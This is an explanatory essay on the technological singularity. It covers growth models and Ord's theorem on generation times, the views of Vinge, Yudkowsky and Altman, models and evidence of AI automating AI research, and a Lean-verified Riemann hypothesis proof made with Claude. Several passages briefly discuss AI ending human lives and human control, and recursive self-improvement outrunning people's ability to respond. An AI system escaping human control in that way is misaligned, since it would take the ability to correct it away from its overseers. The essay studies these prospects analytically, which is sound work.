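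Fast progress is no help in telling where the turn is. Suppose that knowledge X follows the S-shaped curve

dX/dt = rX(K − X)

where K is everything that anyone could know and r is a constant. Progress is fastest when X is half of K. It is equally fast at 40% and at 60%, so someone who measured only the present speed could not tell whether the peak was still to come.

### Altman's gentle singularity

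In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity*, the most widely discussed recent version of the transition reading. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that it was much less strange than one might expect. People, he said, quickly get used to each new ability and then ask for the next. In the 2030s, he expected, people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He also expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought society would become rich enough to consider policies it could not afford before.

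Altman describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is true of an exponential curve. A quantity that doubles every year grows a thousandfold over any ten years, so the past always looks flat in comparison with what lies ahead. But no date on such a curve is special, and the curve contains no singularity.

The essay also describes processes that would raise the growth rate. AI already helps with AI research, which Altman calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and he adds that robots might build the factories that make more robots. If researchers could do a decade's work in a year, the growth rate would rise tenfold and progress would no longer follow a single exponential. People's experience of adapting to slower change would then be a poor guide to how well they would adapt to faster change.

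Altman's best outcome also depends on people first managing to "solve the alignment problem", which Yudkowsky expects them to fail to do. Altman wants to make superintelligence cheap and widely available only after that step. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman's essay tried to persuade readers that everything would be fine when the default was the opposite.

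OpenAI has since offered some evidence for the gentle version. *AI progress and recommendations* (OpenAI, 2025) notes that daily life "just kept going" after computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, June 2026) compares AI with the arrival of electricity in rural America, which changed life gradually and unevenly. The first example shows that a famous milestone can pass quietly. But passing the test does not put a machine beyond human understanding, and electricity could not help design improved versions of itself.

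Altman has shifted his dating of the singularity in both directions. In June 2025 he wrote that people were "past the event horizon". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, he said in an interview that "we are now, like, in the singularity". In December 2026 he placed people "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, notes that the term has no agreed measurable threshold, which allows such different datings within eighteen months.

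Altman's view of the risk changed more than his vocabulary. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, he and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A week later Altman said he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself, would go well. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman wants AI companies to agree on common limits, and that he called this a regretful conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist".

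Altman's reason is close to Vinge's original concern. He wants AI to stay near enough to human ability that people "can still understand and make good predictions about the future", because they may be unable to control what they do not understand. If the limit worked, technology could keep advancing quickly without Vinge's Singularity. Altman does not think the limit has to be permanent, since he expects people to become smarter too.

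Such a limit faces two problems that came up in connection with the 1993 essay. Intelligence has no natural unit, so "relative to people" is hard to measure. Vinge also expected that if any country or company held back, someone else would go ahead. Altman's call for common limits is meant to address the second problem.

### Several events under one name

Sandberg had sorted out some of this confusion by 1998. The writer Damien Broderick reported his three senses of the word in the exchange with Vinge:

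- Transcension: people change into something beyond human, through enhancement or by moving their minds into computers.
- Inflection point: progress reaches its greatest speed and begins to slow.
- Prediction horizon: people can no longer foresee or understand what comes next.

Kurzweil's merger is a transcension, while Korotayev's turning point is an inflection. Vinge replied that the prediction horizon was part of what he had wanted to convey. None of these three ideas includes the claim that people die. Extinction could accompany Kurzweil's merger or the prediction horizon, but that claim would need a separate argument.

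Yudkowsky (2007) divided the discussion differently, into three schools. Accelerating Change, the school he assigns to Kurzweil, holds that new technology speeds up further technological change. In its strong form, it holds that progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions. The Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, holds that minds better than human will make the future different in kind. In its strong form, it holds that nobody can predict what such a mind will do without being equally intelligent. The third school, Intelligence Explosion, includes Good and Yudkowsky himself.

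Proponents of the strong form of this last school compare progress with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.98, a first improvement produces a total of 50, counting itself, and the process dies out. If the average is 1.02, the 500th round alone contains about 20,000 improvements. Yudkowsky does not expect a smooth curve or an infinity, since physical limits would eventually stop the process.

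He points out that the moderate claims of the three schools support one another while the strong ones conflict. Kurzweil, for example, expects human-level AI in 2029 and the merger in 2045, with the old trends continuing in between. This is incompatible with Good's mechanism, because if AI takes over its own improvement in 2029, the trends should speed up well before 2045. It also conflicts with Vinge's claim that nobody can predict what happens once machines surpass people, which would make any date after that guesswork.

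Yudkowsky also dismissed the inflection point, which an old list of frequently asked questions had defined as the moment of fastest progress. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition, and what followed from it. This was a fair criticism of a bare definition, but Korotayev's version is based on data and implies that progress should slow down in the coming decades.

The main readings compare as follows:

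| Reading | What ends | What may continue | Would growth figures reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI | Human lives and human control | The machines' own growth | Not reliably, and perhaps too late |
| Merger | The separation of people and machines | Growth, possibly faster | Only if one chooses a threshold |
| Turning point | A growth regime | Human lives and control | Yes, after enough years of slower growth |
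| Prediction horizon | Human foresight | Any of the others | No |

Korotayev expects progress to slow and Yudkowsky expects a disaster, but both could be right, because progress could slow for decades before somebody built a dangerous machine. They would contradict each other if they gave different dates or probabilities for the same event.

### The comparison with religion

Critics have often described the Singularity as a religious idea in technical language, with a predicted date, a power beyond understanding, and either the end of the world or eternal life. Damien Broderick remarked in 1998 that the timing was unfortunately close to the dates "proposed by the superstitious". Max More thought the idea combined technological excitement with Christian hopes of a new age. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* opens with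 the interviewer citing Yudkowsky and Francis Collins, a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, as examples of smart people who believe preposterous things.

Yudkowsky finds this charge more annoying than any confusion between the three schools. He complains that people who talk about "geek religion" have usually not encountered the actual claims. His reply is good but limited. Whether machines can design better machines does not depend on why someone hopes they can. The comparison to religion also applies equally to catastrophe and salvation, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

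Vinge took the charge more seriously. He suspected that he had come to the subject hoping for reasoned conclusions that would also satisfy "some kind of inner needs", and he thought that any researcher who denied having such a bias was self-deceived. Yudkowsky's 1998 argument that the Singularity was both good and inevitable appealed to him strongly, but he noticed that many successful ideologies had made the same two claims, whether or not they were true. He added that such claims are sometimes true, so people should watch events and compare them with what they had imagined.

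The religious comparison identifies two habits worth avoiding. One is to treat the post-Singularity world as wholly unknowable. Sandberg said this ends "all further inquiry", just as the answer "It is the Will of God" does. The other is to describe the event so vaguely that no evidence could count against the prediction. An "eve" that follows the event itself comes close to this. Vinge avoided it by giving a range of dates, 2005 to 2030, that could turn out to be wrong.

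### From the shape of a curve to its aftermath

If a growth model reaches infinity on a certain date, its rule of growth must stop applying before then. So the blow-up concerns only the growth regime, out of the four things that might end.

In the earlier example, dx/dt = 0.05x², x starts at 1 and becomes infinite in year 20. If the equation holds only until x reaches 1,000, about a week before x would become infinite, x might then stay at 1,000, shrink by 10% a year, or grow by 5% a year. These three histories are identical up to that point, but by year 40 x would be 1,000, about 120, or about 2,650, respectively.

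In 1979 the political scientist Rein Taagepera built a model that can produce several of these endings. Its equations, as Sandberg describes them, connect population, technology and non-renewable resources, and at first they produce hyperbolic growth. If resources run short first, the population levels off and probably declines. If recycling improves in time, hyperbolic growth continues until it meets another limit. If the population becomes very large while resources remain plentiful, growth changes to a double exponential. The outcome depends on resources and recycling, which have almost no effect on the early part of the curve, and the change from one pattern to another can be very quick.

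Luis Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues reached a similar fork in a 2007 study of cities. They found that wealth and innovation grow faster than a city's population. If X is the size of the city, their growth equation is

dX/dt = aX^β − bX

where the first term is the growth that its resources make possible and the second is the cost of upkeep. If β is above 1 and the city is large enough to cover its upkeep, X heads for a blow-up. The study's authors expect resources to run out first, followed by collapse, unless an innovation raises the limit and growth starts again. Each innovation then has to arrive sooner than the last. With a β of 1.2, for instance, a city that has grown 32-fold needs them twice as often. Here the same equation describes a city that collapses and one that keeps escaping collapse, and the difference lies in whether people invent something in time.

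Other writers have made their own predictions about how the growth will end. In 1975, François Meyer and Jacques Vallée found hyperbolic growth in many technologies and concluded that it would end in either "soft regulation" or a catastrophe. Johansen and Sornette thought that humanity might move to "a qualitatively new level". Francis Heylighen, a theorist of complex systems, expects the world's people and machines to form a kind of global organism, much as single cells once joined to form animals. Cells in an animal do well as long as the animal needs them, so even this comparison leaves it uncertain how individual people would fare.

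Physics prevents growth that needs materials or energy from remaining exponential for ever, even if people settle other planets. A civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would fill a volume proportional to t³ after t years, so its volume would be growing by 3% a year after a century and by 0.3% a year after a thousand years. But this limit is too distant to constrain growth over the next few decades.

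In the nineteenth century, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used the word "singular" for a situation that fits the dispute about outcomes better than growth to infinity in a finite time does. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his example of a rock that frost has loosened at the top of a slope. At a watershed between two valleys, "an imperceptible deviation" decides which one the rock will roll into. The equation dx/dt = x − x³ behaves this way. Its solution approaches 1 if x starts a millionth above zero and −1 if x starts a millionth below. x never becomes infinite, but someone who measures it to only five decimal places can't predict the result. At such a point, a small push in the right direction may help more than a better forecast.

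Even a correct forecast of total growth would not show who gains from it. In a 1998 economic model, which Sandberg also describes, Hanson supposes that machines become able to replace human workers, not just assist them. The economy then doubles in months instead of years, but wages fall along with the price of computers. Whether people become richer depends on how much of the capital they still own. If output rises a hundredfold, people have five times as much as before if they receive 5% of it, but only half as much if they receive 0.5%.

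## Models of AI that improves AI, 2017 to 2026

The economists argue that hyperbolic growth ended because extra output no longer produced extra researchers. AI systems that can do research would restore that link. Since 2017, economists and AI researchers have built models of what would follow, most of which start from the same equation.

### Machines in the research equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour. In the standard model, as Ord presents it,

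dA/dt = δL^λ · A^(1−β)

where δ is the productivity of one researcher. This is the research equation that Kremer took from Charles Jones, with 1 − β in place of φ and an exponent λ, at most 1, that allows for duplicated effort. If λ is one half, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. Because ideas get harder to find, β is above 0, and a fixed number of researchers produces growth slower than exponential.

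Now suppose that AI does all the research. If C is the available computing power, or compute, and A is the number of AI researchers that each unit of it can run, then

L = CA

dA/dt = δC^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the general equation for hyperbolic growth, with an exponent of 1 + λ − β. Its solution reaches infinity in a finite time if λ is greater than β, which means that the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the research. Solomonoff made a similar substitution for computer chips in 1985.

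Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at 50% a year. It reaches infinity after 1/(0.2 × 0.5) = 10 years if the exponent is 1.2, but never does if the exponent is 0.8.

| Year | A, exponent 0.8 | A, exponent 1 | A, exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 9 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

After one year, the highest and lowest curves differ by 5%, which is less than the error in any measurement of AI progress. Even the slowest curve rises 32-fold in ten years.

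The start could also be abrupt, because L would jump when AI took over the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of the jump in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. That gives a workforce of 20 million, compared with the thousands of researchers at the leading companies. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than present systems. If λ is one half, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research about 32 times as fast. If λ is also below β, the speedup gradually fades.

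Ord points out that the model describes an "efficiency explosion", in which AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He regards it as a kind of lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

Kendiukhov tried a simpler approach in 2020, using processor speed as a crude measure of intelligence. In this model, human engineers improve AI by 59% a year until it matches human intelligence. AI then takes over the work, and its intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the square of its current level. It reaches infinity 2.2 years later, whatever level counts as human. If the computers of 2020 were a hundredth as powerful as a brain, the whole process would take about 12 years, and a tenfold error in that comparison would move the date by about five years. Changing the exponent has a larger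 effect. If it were 1.2 instead of 2, AI would take almost 11 years to reach infinity after matching human intelligence.

### Tasks that resist automation

In these models, AI can do every part of the work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined what happens if it cannot. They treat production, including research, as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. As machines make some tasks cheap, the remaining ones take up a growing share of the total cost, so growth comes to depend on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

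Suppose AI does 90% of the work in a research project instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then goes ten times as fast, and it can go faster only if people hand over more tasks. If the share left to them shrinks by 20% a year, the maximum speed rises by 25% a year, which is exponential growth. In this extreme case, where no task can replace another, the speed can reach infinity in a finite time only if the human share falls to zero by a fixed date.

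The economist William Nordhaus searched economic data for signs of an approaching singularity, by which he meant a sharp acceleration of growth, not infinite growth. In his model, the outcome depends on how well computing can replace other inputs. According to Kendiukhov, the tests Nordhaus published in 2015 tended to show that the singularity was not near. Those tests are weak evidence about the present because they predate modern AI and use figures for the wider economy. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before most other work, since it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and gives a company a large advantage. A feedback loop inside a few companies could be well advanced before it appeared in national accounts.

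*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that help one another, and finds that they may take off together even if none could alone. Let S be the efficiency of software and H the power of hardware, so that AI labour is S × H. Suppose each field's growth rate is this labour divided by the 1.25th power of the field's own level (S or H). If hardware stands still, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(−0.25) and falls as software improves. If H rises in proportion to S, the growth rate is proportional to S^0.75, and S reaches infinity in a finite time.

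The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other fields. Davidson and colleagues find that this result holds even if some tasks resist automation, as long as machines take over further tasks fast enough. This is compatible with the argument of Aghion and his co-authors. The dispute is then about how quickly the last tasks will be automated, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on that.

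### Estimating the returns to research

Whether λ exceeds β is an empirical question. If research labour and efficiency have both been growing at steady rates, the effects of extra labour and of rising difficulty must have cancelled out. The equation then gives

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research labour

This ratio is the returns to research, and it must be above 1 for a blow-up to occur. For instance, if efficiency quadruples every year while the number of researchers doubles, the ratio is 2.

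The formula can be used to test the objection that research keeps getting harder. In Thorstad's example of chip research, productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014 while computing power doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. The acceleration in Solomonoff's model disappears only if each doubling takes 100% more. The ratio for chips is about 5, far above the threshold. This acceleration did not happen with chips because the research was done by people, and faster chips did not produce more people. The ratio is somewhat overstated because it measures research in money, which buys equipment as well as labour.

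Software is harder to measure. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used the number of people publishing papers in a field to measure research labour. For three areas of AI research, their central estimates of the ratio lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes values below 1.

Across the three areas, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. This makes the exponent 1.39, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the current rate for training efficiency. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start. If doubling times kept shrinking at this rate, efficiency would become infinite after 19 months.

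A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. If λ is really 1 and the ratio of λ to β is unchanged, β is about 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17. This difference is small, and the size of the ratio matters much more, because progress does not accelerate if the ratio is below 1.

The ratio could be wrong for several reasons. Counting authors leaves out people in neighbouring fields who contribute. The estimates cover how efficiently systems are trained, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently a trained system runs. Most estimates also omit improvements made after the main stage of training, and including them would raise the ratio.

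The most discussed source of error is that many software improvements work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A new design saves only 10% of the compute in a small training run but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. If a company discovers the design and then greatly enlarges its training runs, part of the apparent progress in software comes from the extra compute. During an explosion driven by software alone, compute would hardly grow, so that part of the progress would be missing.

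Davidson accepts the point but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably compare each new model with one from a few months or a year earlier, when training runs were not much smaller. In his example, a company triples its compute in a year and measures a 3.3-fold gain in software efficiency, but the gain is only 2.5-fold when measured at the old scale. On a logarithmic scale, this lowers the growth rate by about a quarter. His numbers are only illustrative, but the same correction would lower the average ratio from 1.39 to about 1.06, almost exactly at the threshold.

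### Experiments, compute and time

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here, doubling the pace of progress through labour alone takes 3.5 times as much labour. If the compute for experiments stays fixed, the feedback loop increases only the labour part of the formula. With the averages above, the exponent of the growth equation falls from 1.39 to 1 + 0.55 × 1.40 − 1.01 = 0.76, and the blow-up disappears. This calculation is rough because the estimate of λ already includes some of the benefit of past growth in compute, but it shows that a fairly modest role for experiments can be enough to prevent the blow-up.

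The usual reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If the same machines could run twice as many experiments whenever efficiency doubled, the gain would apply to both parts of the formula and the exponent would return to 1.39. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude that there are possible ways around both the compute needed for experiments and the months needed for training.

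The reply fails if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Suppose a test is informative only at a tenth of the scale of the next major training run. More efficient software lets a company train a more powerful model on the same machines, so the test still occupies a tenth of the machines for just as long. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible in this case. But researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. Companies hold the data that could settle whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

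Even with free experiments, researchers cannot always divide up the work, because some problems have to be solved in order. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues that this limit could delay a blow-up. If extra labour could not raise the pace of research above some maximum, L^λ in the standard equation would have a ceiling, and the exponent on A would fall back to 1 − β. AI researchers that think faster would raise that ceiling. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested such equations on growth rates of a few percent a year, far below the rates an explosion would produce.

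Training data might also run short, because internet text is growing too slowly to support the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can produce their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. This method suits AI research better than biology, because a program can test a change to an AI system, while testing an idea in biology may take a slow and expensive experiment.

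A training run now takes three months or more. If efficiency improved ten times as fast as it does now, it would double every two weeks, so each three-month run would have to deliver about a hundredfold improvement. The equation has no term for training time, so every gain in it is available at once.

### Ord's theorem on generation times

Ord's paper of August 2026 adds the missing delay to the model. He compares the feedback loop to a microphone near its own loudspeaker. The howl rises in steps because each increase in volume has to travel through the air before the microphone picks it up. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. These steps are so short that people usually hear a continuous rise, but a step in AI development can last months or years.

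Take the equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in rounds of the loop. It blows up after one round. If improvements arrive only at the end of each round, the corresponding rule is

new A = A + A²

and A goes through the values 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. When the continuous version is already infinite, the version in steps has reached 2. With rounds of three months, A passes 10⁵² after two years, but it is still finite. A finite number of rounds, each of which adds a finite amount, can never add up to infinity. The same holds for any rule of improvement, however steep, as long as no round is shorter than some minimum.

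In this sequence the doubling time shrinks towards zero. With three-month rounds it falls from three months to less than three weeks by the fourth round. So a shrinking doubling time, which is often taken as the sign of an approaching blow-up, does not establish one. Ord therefore tracks the generation time, the length of a round, separately from the improvement that the round brings. His "Singularity Theorem" states that A blows up if and only if

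- the generation times have a finite sum, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time
- A eventually passes every finite level as the rounds continue

A blow-up requires both conditions. If round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, the improvements are enormous, but the times have no finite sum, so there is no blow-up. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A, the times sum to about 100.6 years, and A becomes infinite at that point. Ord concludes that a blow-up depends almost entirely on how fast the rounds get shorter, and hardly at all on how much each one raises A.

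The blow-up in the second example also requires extremely short rounds. By year 50, A would have risen by only about 69, but a round would already take less than 10⁻²² seconds, far less time than light takes to cross an atom.

Real loops are much slower. In Ord's examples, one cycle takes anywhere from seconds, for an AI system that rewrites the software around itself, to decades, for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technique. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects their gains to run out unless the slower loops also make progress. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that keep shortening the training of their successors, but neither they nor Ord expects this to continue forever.

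In the usual equation, with a power of A, all growth faster than exponential leads to a blow-up. Ord finds that once rounds of improvement take time, growth faster than exponential normally does not blow up. The absence of a blow-up does not make such growth safe, since even a steady tenfold speed-up would leave people a tenth of the time to respond.

As with Osgood's test, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a blow-up. Returns to research above 1 are some evidence for a blow-up, and Ord would also want to know how quickly generation times are falling and how far they can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report these times.

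### Measures that can reach infinity harmlessly

In these equations, A is supposed to measure ability, but ability has no natural unit, so the shape of its growth depends on the scale. For example, chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Because the scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

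Ord shows that the choice of scale matters least for whether A blows up. If A becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm, because the logarithm of a number that grows past every limit also grows past every limit. Researchers who disagree about whether to use a logarithmic scale can therefore still agree about whether there is a blow-up, though not about whether growth is exponential.

Other measures do not rise and fall together in this way. The evaluation organisation METR publishes a "time horizon" for AI systems, based on how long people need for the tasks that the systems can complete. Ord notes that it could become infinite if a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, just as the average time between failures would be infinite for a machine that never failed. An infinite time horizon would be a real achievement, but it would not mean infinite intelligence,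 because the system might still be unable to learn from experience on the job or think of anything original, and another system might do far harder tasks with much less compute.

Efficiency is a less obvious example. Unlimited compute would solve many problems, but much recent progress has come from tasks where a computer can check the answer, and more compute may not help where nobody can write such a check. The quantity in the standard model could then go to infinity while the system remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

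A measure of AI progress can also fail to show an explosion. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to base limits on AI development partly on this measure. Loss falls as models improve, but it cannot fall below a minimum set by the unpredictability of the text, so its curve would flatten even if some ability were growing without limit. It also leaves out everything that models learn in the second stage of training, where they practise solving problems and writing code.

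### An explosion that ends in a plateau

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He sketches a plausible course for an explosion that meets a minimum generation time first and a maximum ability later:

1. People do all the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work and rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
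3. Rounds reach their minimum length, and A grows exponentially again, at a machine's pace.
4. A approaches its maximum, and growth slows and stops.

For example, suppose that each round raises A by 10%, the first round takes 26 weeks, and each later round takes 10% less time than the last. If this went on forever, A would become infinite after 260 weeks, or five years. If no round can take less than a week, however, the rounds reach that minimum ten weeks before A would have become infinite, when A has risen 19-fold. A then grows 142-fold a year, so if its maximum is around a million, it reaches it a little over two years later.

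An observer in the second phase could fit a hyperbola to the data almost perfectly and would still be wrong to conclude that growth would reach infinity. Most of the growth in this example comes after the hyperbola stops applying. The fitted equation would give a good estimate of when growth became very fast, but not of how far it went.

Ord lists several limits that might stop an explosion before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, where writers on the subject often assume it would end. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network far worse than the best possible program. Training data may lack what a system needs to know, especially things people never write down. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, and could still lose a game from a bad enough position. Different explosions might therefore stop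 at very different levels, some not far beyond where they began.

### What has driven progress so far

An explosion driven by software requires software to be an important source of progress. Epoch AI separates software's contribution from hardware's by comparing the abilities of many models with the compute used to train them. If a newer model matches an older one with less compute, its software is more efficient. Chan and colleagues take their 4.5-month doubling time, a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, from an estimate that Ho and colleagues made with this approach in December 2025.

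Kaplan's statement of 4 December 2026 suggests that software matters at least as much as outsiders thought. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

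This supports one half of the case for an explosion, because it means that software has been improving fast. It does not show that software could keep improving without more compute. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if companies use modest amounts of compute for each finished model and large amounts for the experiments that lead to it. In that case, a shortage of compute would slow an explosion.

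Some evidence also suggests that AI progress has begun to accelerate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to four measures of AI ability, and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, systems trained to work through a problem before answering.

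METR looked for the feedback loop inside one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study draws on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

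Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much credit. When researchers become more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute to test their extra ideas. Allowing for that compute brings AI's share below 50%.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers a different explanation for why Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted a training method that OpenAI had already used. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Each company sped up once, and the industry as a whole did not become four times as fast.

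A new training method raises the pace of progress once, to a steady, faster rate, whereas a feedback loop should raise it repeatedly. If AI did all the research and the average estimates of returns were right, the pace would double again in under ten months. Anthropic is well short of having AI do all its research. According to the company's own figures, reported by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

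## Vinge's dates and signs compared with the record to December 2026

Vinge gave a range of dates for the Singularity and a set of signs to watch for, some pointing towards it and some away from it.

| Sign | When Vinge gave it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over higher and higher levels of work | 1993 | Met in programming and mathematics |
| Lasting technological unemployment | 1993, more exactly in 1998 | Mixed |
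| Research is no longer short of skilled people | 1998 | Mixed |
| People train or grow large software instead of engineering it | 1998 | Met |
| The Singularity becomes a commonplace idea | 1993 | Too vague to fail |
| Against: hardware stops improving | 1993 | Slower, but has not stopped |
| Against: software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power | 1998 | Too vague to fail |
| Against: failed software projects destroy the demand for better hardware | 2007 | Has not happened |

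### A date that did not move

In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He kept to that forecast, although AI forecasters often push their dates back as the years pass. In notes for a talk in July 2010, Vinge (2010) mentions friends who asked, "So Vernor, are we on schedule?" He told them that they were. A year later, he repeated the forecast in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (Ottinger, 2011), barring catastrophes such as a world nuclear war.

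Vinge put his forecast more strongly in *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), a short interview for the magazine of the consulting firm Roland Berger. He said that if superhuman intelligence was possible at all, he would be surprised not to see it by 2030, and that only a civilisation-ending catastrophe could prevent or postpone it. This leaves out the most common way for a forecast to fail, which is that the event is possible but takes longer than predicted, for example until 2045.

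Vinge died on 20 March 2024, aged 79, according to Slashdot's *Vernor Vinge, Father of the Tech Singularity, Has Died At Age 79* (2024). *VALE* (2024), an episode of the podcast The Next Billion Seconds, reruns a 2019 conversation that its makers call one of his last interviews.

The first half of Vinge's forecast came true, since nobody built a superhuman mind before 2005. That was the easier half to get right, although I. J. Good had thought that one would probably be built in the twentieth century.

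Whether the Singularity has already happened depends on the definition. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, required creatures that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and no known system does that. A year later he admitted that some versions might be hard to recognise. For example, if humanity and its networks together became a superhuman being, people might still be arguing about whether the Singularity had occurred.

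### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In *Signs of the Singularity*, a 2008 article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge borrowed an image from Hanson to describe the tasks that only people could do. These tasks were once a continent, but by the end of the twentieth century rising water had turned it into an archipelago. Vinge asked whether any of the islands was safe.

Research mathematics had looked safer from automation than most work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably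 more Lean code than people have ever written. Alpöge put it at more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*.

Computers checked the proof in about a day, too little time for anyone to read a proof of that length. The check had to establish that the steps were valid and that they led to the right theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library that experts had already vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement, and several separately written programs accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 of the proof's modules without an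 error and found that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

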